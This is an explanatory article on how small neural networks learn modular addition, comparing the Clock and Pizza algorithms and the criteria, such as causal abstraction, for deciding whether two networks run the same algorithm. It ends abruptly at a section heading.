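# Deciding whether neural networks have learned the same algorithm for modular addition

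## The modular addition task and the networks trained on it

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed whole number n, called the modulus. The sum of two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and n − 1, is the remainder when a + b is divided by n. On a twelve-hour clock, n = 12 and 8 + 6 = 2, because six hours after 8 o'clock it is 2 o'clock. With n = 59, the sum 40 + 30 = 70 wraps around to 11.

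In recent years researchers have trained many small neural networks on this task and then tried to work out how the networks do it. The second step is an example of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's outputs by the parts and calculations inside it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, describe the task as "a canonical problem" for studying learning in such controlled settings. It suits this work because every pair of inputs has one right answer and there are only n² pairs, or 3,481 for n = 59. A researcher can therefore run a network on every possible input and record every internal value, which nobody can do with a language model.

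A successful network must also contain a non-linear step worth finding, because no purely linear calculation separates the right answers from the wrong ones. There are several exact ways to do the sum, so we can infer very little about a network's method from a correct answer. A network could memorise all 3,481 answers, or it could turn the numbers into angles and add the angles. If n has factors, it could add the remainders for each factor separately and combine the results. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) also cites a solution that Andrey Gromov constructed in 2023 for a network whose neurons square their inputs.

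Accuracy does not distinguish the trained networks either, so any differences between them lie in their internal workings. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, used n = 59, trained on a random 80% of the pairs, and kept only the runs that scored 100% on the other 20%. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, were the first to reverse-engineer such a network. They used n = 113 and trained on only 30% of the pairs. Their networks memorised the training pairs early but began to get the others right only after around 10,000 passes through the data, a delay that researchers call grokking. By the end of training, these networks were also close to perfect.

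### From two numbers to a prediction

An input such as 7 must be converted to a list of numbers, or vector, before a network can use it. The simplest choice is a one-hot vector, which has n entries, all 0 except for a 1 in the position that stands for the input. The alternative is an embedding, where each number's vector, often 128 entries long, comes from a table that is adjusted during training. E_a and E_b denote the embedding vectors of the two inputs.

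Each neuron then computes a weighted sum of its incoming values, called its preactivation, and applies a non-linear function to it. In these networks the function is nearly always ReLU, which sets negative values to 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The final layer produces n scores, called logits, one for each possible answer, and the network predicts the answer with the highest logit. A network that consists only of such layers is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

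A transformer also uses attention. It treats the two inputs as a sequence of two positions, and attention gives each position a weighted sum of (transformed) vectors from both. Normally the network computes the weights from the vectors themselves. To be able to turn this off, Zhong and colleagues introduced an "attention rate" α and replaced the attention matrix M with αM + (1 − α)J, where J is a matrix of ones. The attention is ordinary, or learnable, when α = 1 and constant when α = 0, because every weight is then 1 whatever the inputs are.

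Five kinds of network appear in the comparisons:

| Network | What the first layer of neurons receives | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot MLP | the two one-hot lists, usually side by side | |
| MLP-Add | E_a + E_b | Model α |
| MLP-Concat | E_a and E_b side by side | Model δ |
| Transformer, constant attention | E_b plus a fixed linear function of E_a + E_b | Model A, Attention 0.0 |
| Transformer, learnable attention | E_b plus a mixture of E_a and E_b whose weights depend on a and b | Model B, Attention 1.0 |

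(The table leaves out the small vectors that mark position in a transformer. The extra E_b is there because the transformer reads its answer at the second position and carries that position's own vector forward.)

The constant-attention transformer is nearly equivalent to MLP-Add. Without the extra E_b, its neurons would receive only the sum of the two embeddings. With learnable attention, however, a weight that depends on a and b multiplies a vector that also depends on a or b, so the network can multiply the inputs before they reach any neuron. One of the proposed algorithms requires this multiplication.

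In the other four networks, a first-layer neuron's preactivation is a weighted sum of the inputs, so it always has the form u(a) + v(b), possibly plus a constant. In MLP-Add, u and v are the same function because both numbers pass through the same embedding table and the same weights. In MLP-Concat, training can shape u and v separately. To describe a first-layer neuron, we therefore only need to describe u and v, which look like waves in trained networks.

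### Numbers on a circle

Wrap-around suggests a circle, and a circle is what the networks tend to find. To place the number a on a circle with frequency f, one takes the point

(cos(2πfa/n), sin(2πfa/n)).

With n = 12 and f = 1, this is the clock face. A higher frequency puts the same numbers on the same circle in a different order, because each step from a to a + 1 moves f places round. For n = 59 and f = 17, the number 1 sits 17 places from 0, and 7 is next to 0, since 17 × 7 = 119, which is 1 more than 2 × 59. Frequencies f and n − f give the same circle run in opposite directions, so for n = 59 only 29 frequencies are distinct. An embedding of 128 entries has room for several circles at once. Nanda and colleagues found six frequencies in the embedding of their main network, and the later layers made significant use of five of them.

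Networks learn the circle without being designed to. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), a study of the geometry of these solutions, lists seven papers that report the circle and calls it a "robust empirical regularity", found in the weights of the last layer as well as in the embeddings. That may be a slight overstatement, since only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained passed their test for circular embeddings. Others had embeddings that formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves. McCracken and colleagues offer an explanation. The usual plots show the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and if one axis carries a wave of frequency 8 and the other a wave of frequency 35, the plot looks tangled even though each wave is clean. This seems right for the looping curves, but it is less clear that it explains all the networks that failed the test, because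 the test scores each direction separately and a clean wave passes regardless of what is on the other axis.

### Finding a neuron's frequency

The tool for detecting waves is the discrete Fourier transform. Given a list of n values x_0, …, x_(n−1), it computes for each frequency k the number

X_k = Σ_j x_j · e^(−2πijk/n),

where i is the square root of −1 and j runs from 0 to n − 1. In effect it multiplies the list by a test wave that repeats k times and adds up the products. If the list contains no wave of that frequency, the positive and negative products cancel and X_k is 0. If it does, X_k is large; its size gives the strength of the wave and its angle gives the phase, that is, how far the wave is shifted.

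He and colleagues applied this to the weights of a network with 512 neurons and n = 23. Each neuron's transform had one large entry and almost nothing elsewhere, and together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies. In networks with embeddings, it is easier to work from the preactivations. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, fill a 59 × 59 table with a neuron's preactivation on every pair (a, b) and apply the two-dimensional version of the transform, which detects waves in a and b together. The strongest frequency in the result is the neuron's frequency.

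What this procedure finds in the first layer is, to a good approximation, what McCracken and colleagues named the simple neuron:

N(a, b) = cos(2πfa/n + φL) + cos(2πfb/n + φR).

Here f is the frequency, which is the same for both inputs, and φL and φR are the phases for a and b. The formula leaves out the height of the waves, which varies between neurons. It contains no product of a wave in a with a wave in b. The two-dimensional transform can check this, because a sum of two separate waves shows up only in entries where one of the two frequencies is 0, whereas a product shows up where each frequency is f or its mirror image n − f.

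Suppose n = 59, f = 1, and the phases are such that the first wave peaks at a = 10 and the second at b = 15. The preactivation is then 2 for the pair (10, 15), shrinks as either number moves away from its peak, and eventually turns negative, at which point ReLU sets it to 0. McCracken and colleagues also model the neuron's weights to the logits as a wave of frequency 1, with its peak at 10 + 15 = 25. So the neuron raises the logit for 25 whenever the inputs are near 10 and 15, but it raises the logits for 24 and 26 almost as much, and it responds to (11, 15) almost as strongly as to (10, 15). One such neuron identifies the sum only very roughly, so accuracy has to come from many of them together. The networks of He and colleagues follow the same rule in the special case where both inputs share one set of weights, so φL = φR and the outgoing wave's phase is twice the incoming wave's.

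If the formula holds, two neurons of the same frequency can differ only in their phases. In MLP-Add, φL and φR must be equal, for the reason given above, while in MLP-Concat they can vary independently.

Training tends to produce such neurons, but not always. In He and colleagues' theoretical account of this tendency, several frequencies compete inside each neuron early in training, and the one with the largest initial strength and the best-aligned phase outgrows the rest. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single ReLU neuron trained on the full table without weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) need not settle on one frequency. The simple neuron is therefore best read as a description of what networks with many neurons usually learn, and researchers have to check for it in each network they study.

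### What hangs on two networks being alike

Taking a network apart is slow work, and people do it in the hope that the result will hold for more than one network. That hope has a name, the universality hypothesis: networks trained on similar tasks form similar internal solutions. If it is true, one interpretation can serve many networks. If it is false, each new network may have to be interpreted from scratch. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues add a further worry, that if small networks trained on one sum can learn circuits with nothing in common, a large language model might hold many unrelated circuits for the same task at the same time. (A circuit is a group of parts that together carry out a recognisable piece of the work. In this literature the word usually means everything that operates at one frequency, though elsewhere it can stand for anything from a few neurons to most of the network.)

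McCracken and colleagues complain that researchers who call networks "similar" rarely say whether they mean the features, the roles of neurons, the circuits or the overall algorithm. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), distinguishes a weak claim, that networks share algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong one, that the internal encodings themselves converge. Only the strong claim gives much reason to expect detailed findings about one model to hold for another. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) offers suggestive evidence from outside arithmetic. It compares five copies of an early language model, each trained from scratch, and finds neurons whose activity is highly correlated across the copies; over 80% of these neurons remain highly correlated at later stages of training. But correlated activity is one of several possible measures, and *There Will Be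 a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) warns that how far networks appear to converge depends crucially on which measure is used.

Researchers disagree about whether networks trained on modular addition learn the same algorithm, though the task should allow a clear answer. Zhong and colleagues report that small changes to the set-up lead networks to qualitatively different algorithms on the same data. In their standard examples, a transformer with learnable attention uses the Clock, which adds the angles of the two inputs and which Nanda and colleagues had already described, while one with constant attention uses the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle. This looked like a counterexample to universality in a very simple setting. In work presented at ICLR 2026, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that both kinds of transformer implement the same algorithm and that the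 first-layer activity has the same shape in each. Part of their evidence comes from reanalysing the Clock and Pizza models that Zhong and colleagues had published. Since the two groups reached opposite conclusions about identical weights, at least some of the disagreement must be about what to measure and what should count as the same algorithm.

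## The Clock and Pizza algorithms

The Clock and Pizza algorithms both place the two inputs as points on a circle, combine them into a single point, and compare that point with the position of every possible answer. They differ in the second step, where the Clock adds the angles and the Pizza averages the points.

A network runs either calculation at several frequencies at once and adds the logits. The formulas below are for one frequency f, where w = 2πf/n.

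### The Clock

The Clock has three steps.

1. Place the inputs at (cos(wa), sin(wa)) and (cos(wb), sin(wb)).
2. Multiply their coordinates to get the point at the summed angle:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, take the dot product of this point with (cos(wc), sin(wc)). The result is the logit:

cos(w(a+b−c)).

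The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Wrap-around needs no extra step, because a full turn returns a point to where it started. The second step is the difficult one, because it requires multiplying coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Neither a weighted sum nor a ReLU can do this exactly, but learnable attention can.

In exact arithmetic, one frequency would be enough for a prime n, but the right answer's logit would be only slightly higher than the next highest. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with n = 113. At frequency 14, the right answer has a logit of 1 and the answer 8 places away has 0.998. Adding frequency 35 rules out that wrong answer, because its logit there is −0.990. The answer 16 places away still scores almost as high as the right one, with 0.994 and 0.961 at the two frequencies, until a third frequency, 52, lowers its total. With five frequencies,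 the right answer's logit is well above all the others.

### Evidence for the Clock in a trained network

Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm by reverse-engineering a one-layer transformer with learnable attention and 512 neurons. The transformer's output is read at a third position, an equals sign, rather than at b. They called the algorithm "Fourier multiplication", and Zhong and colleagues later named it "Clock".

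They worked from the output end. The weights that connect the neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of waves at five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With a cosine and a sine for each, that makes ten directions, and a reconstruction from these ten alone missed the real weights by less than 0.55% of their size. Next they measured what the neurons supply along each direction. For the cosine of frequency 14 it was

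44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb),

which is the Clock's identity with slightly unequal coefficients. Along the ten directions, a single wave in a + b accounted for between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. A weighted sum of five Clock logits, one for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's logits over all inputs and answers.

A good fit could still miss what the network depends on, so they also ran ablations, in which they deleted or replaced part of the network and measured the effect on the loss. The loss is low when the network gives the right answer a probability close to 1. Guessing evenly among 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7.

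| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons by fitted formulas in waves of one frequency | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in a + b from the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' output | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Delete the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits by the weighted sum of five Clock logits | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

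Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, but deleting any other frequency did not. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, gave similar results with three or four key frequencies each. Their losses rose to between 6.5 and 11 without the key frequencies, and fell to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ when only those frequencies remained.

This is strong evidence that the logits come from waves in a + b, but weaker evidence for the Clock's second step, because every change listed in the table affects the neurons' output or the logits. Any method that produces cos(w(a+b)) in the neurons' output would pass the same tests.

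The direct evidence for multiplication comes from the attention layer, which has four heads, or separate attention mechanisms that run side by side. In each head, the weight on the first input is close to 0.5 + g(a) − g(b), where g is a wave of one frequency. This formula accounts for 98% to 99% of the variance, and the second input gets the remaining weight. If v(a) and v(b) are the vectors that the head carries over from the two inputs, a little algebra gives its output as

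(v(a) + v(b))/2 + (g(a) − g(b)) · (v(a) − v(b)).

The first term is a plain average, and the second contains products of waves in a with waves in b, as the Clock requires. In two of the heads, v is mostly a wave of the same frequency as g (35 in one head and 52 in the other), so these heads compute the right products. The other two heads have nearly opposite weights and nearly identical vectors, so their product terms cancel, and together they pass on v(a) + v(b) at all five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues interpret this pair as a way to make the embeddings larger.

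On these figures, frequencies 14, 41 and 42 seem to reach the neurons mainly as sums. If so, the ReLU layer is mostly responsible for turning them into waves in a + b. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that the original account describes what goes into that layer and what comes out, but not how the layer converts one into the other. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later found that the first-layer preactivations of a supposed Clock network form the disc expected of a Pizza network.

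### The Pizza

A transformer with constant attention cannot multiply its inputs before they reach the neurons, yet it learns modular addition just as well. Zhong and colleagues proposed the Pizza algorithm to explain how.

Its first step is the same as the Clock's. Its second is to average the two points, which gives

((cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2, (sin(wa) + sin(wb))/2).

Two standard identities turn these sums into products:

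cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x−y)/2) cos((x+y)/2)
sin x + sin y = 2 cos((x−y)/2) sin((x+y)/2).

With x = wa and y = wb, the midpoint becomes

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The bracket fixes a direction that depends only on the sum of the inputs, and the factor in front fixes the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends only on the inputs' difference. All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one straight line through the centre. The points closer to this line than to any other answer's line fill two opposite slices of the disc, which give the Pizza algorithm its name.

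The midpoint's direction is w(a+b)/2, half the angle we want, and when the factor in front is negative, the midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre. Doubling the angle solves both problems, because the 180° difference between opposite directions becomes a full turn.

Absolute values can do the doubling, at least approximately, because of the relation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

The two sides agree exactly at every multiple of 45° and differ by at most 0.17 in between. ReLU neurons can supply the absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Let m be the factor cos(w(a−b)/2) and t the angle w(a+b)/2, so that the midpoint is (m cos t, m sin t). Then

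|m cos t| − |m sin t| = |m| (|cos t| − |sin t|) ≈ |m| cos(w(a+b)).

The same operation on axes turned by 45° gives approximately |m| sin(w(a+b)). The network now has both coordinates of a point at the angle w(a+b), and the final step is the Clock's dot product with (cos(wc), sin(wc)). The logit is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The Pizza's logit is the Clock's logit multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how far apart the inputs are.

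Trained networks use more neurons than this recipe needs. In one attention-free network that Zhong and colleagues examined weight by weight, 44 hidden units served a single circle. Together they contributed approximately 8 cos(2t + 2) to one output direction, a scaled and shifted cosine of the doubled angle. Yip and colleagues explain the good fit by treating the sum over neurons as an approximate integral. A simpler recipe takes the absolute value of the midpoint's dot product with (cos(wc/2), sin(wc/2)), but Zhong and colleagues report that networks do not commonly learn it.

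Because the details vary, Zhong and colleagues identify the Pizza algorithm by the factor that depends on a − b, rather than by any particular circuit. They justify this with the lemma that any weighted sum of cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y that stays the same when x and y are swapped must equal cos((x−y)/2) multiplied by some function of x + y.

The proof uses symmetry, which requires the two cosines to have equal weights, and likewise the two sines. The expression is therefore α(cos x + cos y) + β(sin x + sin y). By the two identities above, both sums have cos((x−y)/2) as a factor.

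In MLP-Add, the part of a preactivation that belongs to one frequency is such a sum whatever weights the network learns. The ReLU also preserves the factor as long as the neuron adds no constant, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number. The lemma does not extend to a whole network, though, because a network can be symmetric in a and b overall while some of its parts are not. For this step, Zhong and colleagues rely on having observed the pattern in trained networks.

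### Two sums on a clock face

With n = 12 and f = 1, each number is 30° from the next. To compute 10 + 3, the Clock adds the angles of the two inputs, 300° and 90°, to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The logit for 1 is 1, the logits for its neighbours 0 and 2 are 0.87, and the logit for 7, on the opposite side, is −1.

The Pizza algorithm uses the midpoint of the same two points, which is (0.25, 0.067). It lies at an angle of 15° and only 0.26 from the centre, which matches the formula, since |cos 105°| ≈ 0.26. Doubling 15° gives 30°, the angle for the answer 1. The recipe with absolute values gives the point (0.18, 0.09), whose angle is about 27° rather than 30°. This is still much closer to the angle for 1 than to the angle for any other number.

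The sum 1 + 0 has the same answer. Its midpoint also lies at 15°, but its distance from the centre is cos 15° ≈ 0.97. The logit for 1 is therefore 0.97 and the logits for its neighbours are 0.84, a lead of 0.13. For 10 + 3 the corresponding logits are 0.26 and 0.22, a lead of less than 0.04. Both answers are correct, but a much smaller disturbance would make the second answer wrong.

### Opposite inputs and how networks handle them

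The weakness is worst when the inputs are directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds to 8 and the second to 10. The factor is |cos 90°| = 0, so every logit is 0 and the answer cannot be recovered. On the clock face this affects 12 of the 144 ordered pairs. When n is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but with n = 59 the factor still falls to about 0.03 for the most nearly opposite pairs.

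Using several frequencies is one remedy, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In the constant-attention transformer that Zhong and colleagues studied most closely, the main circles had frequencies 3, 17 and 44. For inputs that differ by 10, the Pizza factor is about 0.03 at frequency 3 and 0.13 at frequency 44, but 0.93 at frequency 17, so the network can use the frequency-17 circle to find the answer.

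They tested this by keeping only a few of the directions in which the embeddings vary most. With one circle left, the network got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts. With the six leading directions, enough for three circles, it got 91.4% right. Their transformer with learnable attention reached 100% with the six leading directions, and with only one circle, its accuracy did not depend on a − b.

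There is also a more specific remedy, which Zhong and colleagues named the "accompanying" Pizza. It places the inputs on a second circle at twice the frequency, so that two numbers opposite each other on the first circle land on the same spot. By the same identities as before, the midpoint on this circle is

cos(w(a−b)) · (cos(w(a+b)), sin(w(a+b))).

The angle is already the right one, so no doubling is necessary. The network takes the dot product with (cos(wc), sin(wc)) and reverses the sign, which gives the logit

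−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)).

For opposite inputs, cos(w(a−b)) is −1, so the factor −cos(w(a−b)) is +1 and the right answer gets full support, whereas the main Pizza gives it none. On the clock face, 1 and 7 both move to 60°. Reversing the sign turns 60° into 240°, the position of 8.

For inputs that are close together, the accompanying Pizza pushes against the right answer, so it has to be the weaker of the two. The last column below adds it at half strength, a value chosen for illustration:

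| Sum | Main Pizza factor | Accompanying factor | Main plus half of accompanying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 0 | 0.97 | −0.87 | 0.53 |
| 10 + 3 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 1 + 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

At this strength, the total stays between 0.5 and 0.75 for all inputs. The blind spot is gone, and so is most of the dependence on a − b.

Zhong and colleagues tested how much trained networks rely on accompanying circles by removing them. The network with frequencies 3, 17 and 44 had an accompanying circle for each of its three main ones, and removing all three accompanying circles lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. In a constant-attention network stopped after 600 passes through the data, removing one accompanying circle lowered accuracy more, from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these circles form early to cover the blind spots and that weight decay later shrinks them. The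 two measurements are consistent with this conjecture but are weak evidence for it.

Yip and colleagues found the same correction inside individual neurons, where it played a larger role. In their constant-attention transformers, most neurons carried a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, and its effect on the logits had the same form as an accompanying Pizza. This explained why their main network's logits fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula (R² of 0.98 against 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit), even though its attention was constant. A ReLU is half the identity function plus half an absolute value, and when they counted only the absolute-value half, the Pizza formula fitted better (0.99 against 0.85).

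The two findings are compatible, since a correction can greatly change the size of the logits without changing which one is highest. Zhong and colleagues also trained with a weight decay of 2, while Yip and colleagues used 0.01. If weight decay shrinks the accompanying waves, we would expect more of them to remain in the models Yip and colleagues trained.

Both remedies are for neurons that respond to a and b with the same phase. If the phases differ, as MLP-Concat allows, the factor becomes cos((w(a−b) + φL − φR)/2). The value of a − b where this is zero depends on the phase difference, so the neurons need not share a blind spot.

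### What the two share and where they differ

Both algorithms use circular embeddings, score the answers with the same dot product, benefit from having several frequencies and give the same prediction. Their logit formulas also overlap heavily. Over all input pairs, the Pizza factor averages 2/π, or about 0.64, and its square averages 1/2, so the Clock formula accounts for (2/π)² ÷ (1/2) ≈ 0.81 of the variance in a perfect Pizza's logits. The Pizza formula accounts for the same share of the variance in a perfect Clock's logits. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports the same figure for artificial logits. A fairly good fit to one formula is therefore little reason to reject the other.

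The algorithms do differ on two things that one can observe from outside. One is how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings. Differentiating the Clock's logit shows that it rises fastest when E_a moves in the direction w(c−b), or when E_b moves in the direction w(c−a). These directions are w(a−b) apart, so in general they do not match. The Pizza's logit depends on the embeddings only through their average, so the same small change to either has the same effect. (In MLP-Add this is true whatever the network learns, because the neurons only ever receive the sum.)

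The second difference between the algorithms is in the logit of the right answer. When c = a + b, this logit is 1 for the Clock, whatever the inputs, and |cos(w(a−b)/2)| for the Pizza, which falls as the inputs move apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues based one metric, gradient symmetricity, on the first difference and another, distance irrelevance, on the second. The second difference is less reliable because accompanying waves can flatten the right answer's logit in a network that only averages its inputs.

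## Criteria for calling two learned algorithms the same

Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance can show that two networks differ in some respect. To conclude that the networks run different algorithms, we also need an equivalence criterion, a rule for which differences to ignore. The conclusion depends on this rule because any two trained networks differ at least in the last decimal places of their weights, and any two accurate ones give the same answers.

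The table lists six criteria, roughly from strict to loose.

| Criterion | What it ignores | A pair it merges | A pair it separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, up to reordering and rescaling neurons | the order of the neurons and the scale of each one | a network and a shuffled copy | two training runs of the same network |
| Equal activations, up to a linear map | also phases and the number of neurons | two MLP-Adds with the same frequencies but different phases | two MLP-Adds with different frequencies |
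| Equal shape of activations | also frequencies, and any bending or stretching | two MLP-Adds with one frequency each, 1 and 5 | MLP-Add and an MLP-Concat with independent phases |
| Same causal steps under intervention | whatever the algorithm's variables leave out | Clock and Pizza, if the only variable is the sum | Clock and Pizza, if the sum's cosine and sine are separate variables |
| Same abstract template | how the network carries out each step | Clock and Pizza | Clock and a memorised table |
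| Same input-output function | everything inside the network | Clock and a memorised table | a network that scores 100% and one that scores 99.7% |

The order is only rough because the criteria measure different properties. Two networks can have activations of the same shape and still fail a causal test, for instance if their later layers use that shape differently.

### From equal weights to equal answers

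The strictest criterion counts two networks as having learned the same algorithm only if their weights differ by reordering neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, or by rescaling neurons in ways that leave the output unchanged. For example, tripling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 has no effect on the output, because ReLU(3x) = 3 ReLU(x). This criterion is good for recognising copies, but training almost never produces the same weights twice. Even the number of key frequencies varied among the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained, and reordering neurons cannot remove that difference. Under this criterion, a network's algorithm would also change with every further step of training.

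A looser criterion allows any linear map between the activations. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, measure how well such a map can turn each network's activations into the other's. A linear map can remove differences in phase, since cos(wa + φ) is a weighted sum of cos(wa) and sin(wa), but it can't remove differences in frequency, because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full set of inputs. For example, no weighted sum of waves at frequency 1 gives a wave at frequency 5. The drawback is that two networks that follow the same procedure at different frequencies are classed as different.

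Requiring the map to work in both directions can distinguish MLP-Add from MLP-Concat. At a given frequency, MLP-Add's first-layer preactivations contain only cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb), whereas MLP-Concat's can keep all four waves separate. A linear map can therefore produce MLP-Add's preactivations from MLP-Concat's, but not the reverse. The criterion also separates the Clock from the Pizza after their second step, because cos(w(a+b)) is uncorrelated with every wave in a alone or in b alone.

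Comparing shapes removes the dependence on frequency. With n = 59, changing the frequency from 1 to 5 sends the 3,481 input pairs to the same set of points in a different order. The shape can still depend on the phases. At one frequency, the preactivations fill a disc if each neuron has the same phase for both inputs, and form a torus, the surface of a ring, if the phases are independent. However, a shape describes only what a layer contains and doesn't show how later layers use it.

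An abstract template is a list of steps that leaves open how to carry out each one. McCracken and colleagues give the example of breadth-first search, which visits all the neighbours of a point before the neighbours' neighbours, whether the program stores them in a queue or a linked list. They place the Clock and the Pizza under one template, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The risk is making a template so loose that everything fits it. "Represent the inputs, combine them, read off the answer" describes both algorithms, but also a memorised table. A template is only useful as a criterion if whoever proposes it states which accurate networks would fail it.

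The loosest criterion treats two networks as the same if they give the same answers. All perfectly accurate networks then count as running the same algorithm, whatever their internal workings. Yet even a few different answers make two networks count as different, so a Pizza network that lost its accompanying circles, and a few correct answers with them, would count as running a different algorithm. Comparing logits instead of predictions makes the criterion so strict that almost every network is unique.

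### Testing a network against the Clock

Causal abstraction compares a network with a candidate algorithm by making the same change inside both and checking that the same result follows. Two networks count as having learned the same algorithm if one algorithm passes this test on both. In the general definition from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm is a set of variables, each of which depends only on the inputs and earlier variables. An alignment map is an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, with a separate group of coordinates for each variable and possibly some left over.

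The usual test is an interchange intervention. We run the network on a base input and a source input, overwrite one variable's coordinates in the base run with those from the source run, and then complete the base run. We make the same swap in the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

For example, with n = 12 and f = 1, the Clock's variables are C = cos(w(a+b)) and D = sin(w(a+b)). Suppose a network has two middle neurons that hold the point (C, D) rotated by 45°, so that neither neuron holds C by itself. The alignment map rotates the point back to (C, D).

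1. On the base input 3 + 4, the neurons hold (−0.26, −0.97). The map gives C = −0.87 and D = −0.5, which is the position of 7.
2. On the source input 10 + 3, the neurons hold (0.26, 0.97). The map gives C = 0.87 and D = 0.5, the position of 1.
3. We put the source's C into the base run, which gives (0.87, −0.5). Turned by 45° again, this is (0.97, 0.26), and the network continues from there.
4. The same swap in the Clock gives a point at 330°, so its answer is 11.

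The network passes if it also answers 11. This is a demanding test, since 11 is the answer to neither sum. There are 144 × 144 = 20,736 ways to choose a base and a source. (With n = 12, more than a quarter of them leave the Clock with a tie, and we would have to exclude those.)

In a network that holds the Pizza's midpoint, we align the midpoint's two coordinates with C and D. The midpoint is (−0.25, 0.93) for 3 + 4 and (0.25, 0.07) for 10 + 3. The swap gives (0.25, 0.93), which lies at 75°. Doubling the angle gives 150°, so the network answers 5 where the Clock answers 11. If we change the base input to 1 + 6, which has the same sum as 3 + 4, the Clock still answers 11 but the Pizza network answers 3.

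The Pizza algorithm's dependence on a − b shows up in the swaps whatever linear map we choose. Pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. Changing the base from 3 + 4 to 1 + 6 therefore shrinks the coordinate taken from the base but not the one taken from the source, which changes the direction of the mixed point.

The result is different if we describe the Clock with only one middle variable, the sum, and align that variable with the whole point. Each swap then replaces everything the network has computed from the base input, so the network gives its answer for the source input. Any accurate network whose information all goes through that layer passes, including the Pizza network. The two networks therefore count as the same algorithm under this description, although they count as different algorithms under the description with two variables.

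### Many explanations for one network

I chose the alignments above by hand. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched through all possible alignments, using networks small enough to allow it. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained on XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. XOR is modular addition with n = 2.

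One search checked every sub-network and found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were 535.8 ways to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, so that the gates always match the activations, which makes about 45,500 readings in total. A second search started from two different logical formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for the formulas' intermediate steps. It found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each formula.

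These totals overstate the problem for our purposes, because Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible when they place the same algorithm in different neurons. Someone who wants to know which algorithm a network runs may not care which neurons run it. But Méloux and colleagues tried only two different formulas, and both passed the causal test perfectly on the same network.

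Ambiguity increased with network size. As the width of the hidden layers grew from 2 to 5 neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that starts from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

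If the Clock algorithm fits network A and the Pizza algorithm fits network B, the networks may still have learned the same algorithm, because the Clock might fit B equally well. We therefore have to test every candidate on both networks, and even a candidate that fits both may be one of many that do.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether this lack of uniqueness is a problem at all. One pragmatic reply is that an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and control the network, and several explanations may do so. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics involve different entities but give the same experimental predictions. This reply is reasonable for someone who wants to use a single network, but it is less helpful for deciding whether two networks are the same, because when each has several good explanations, the answer may depend on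 which ones we compare. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one.

### How flexible an alignment may be

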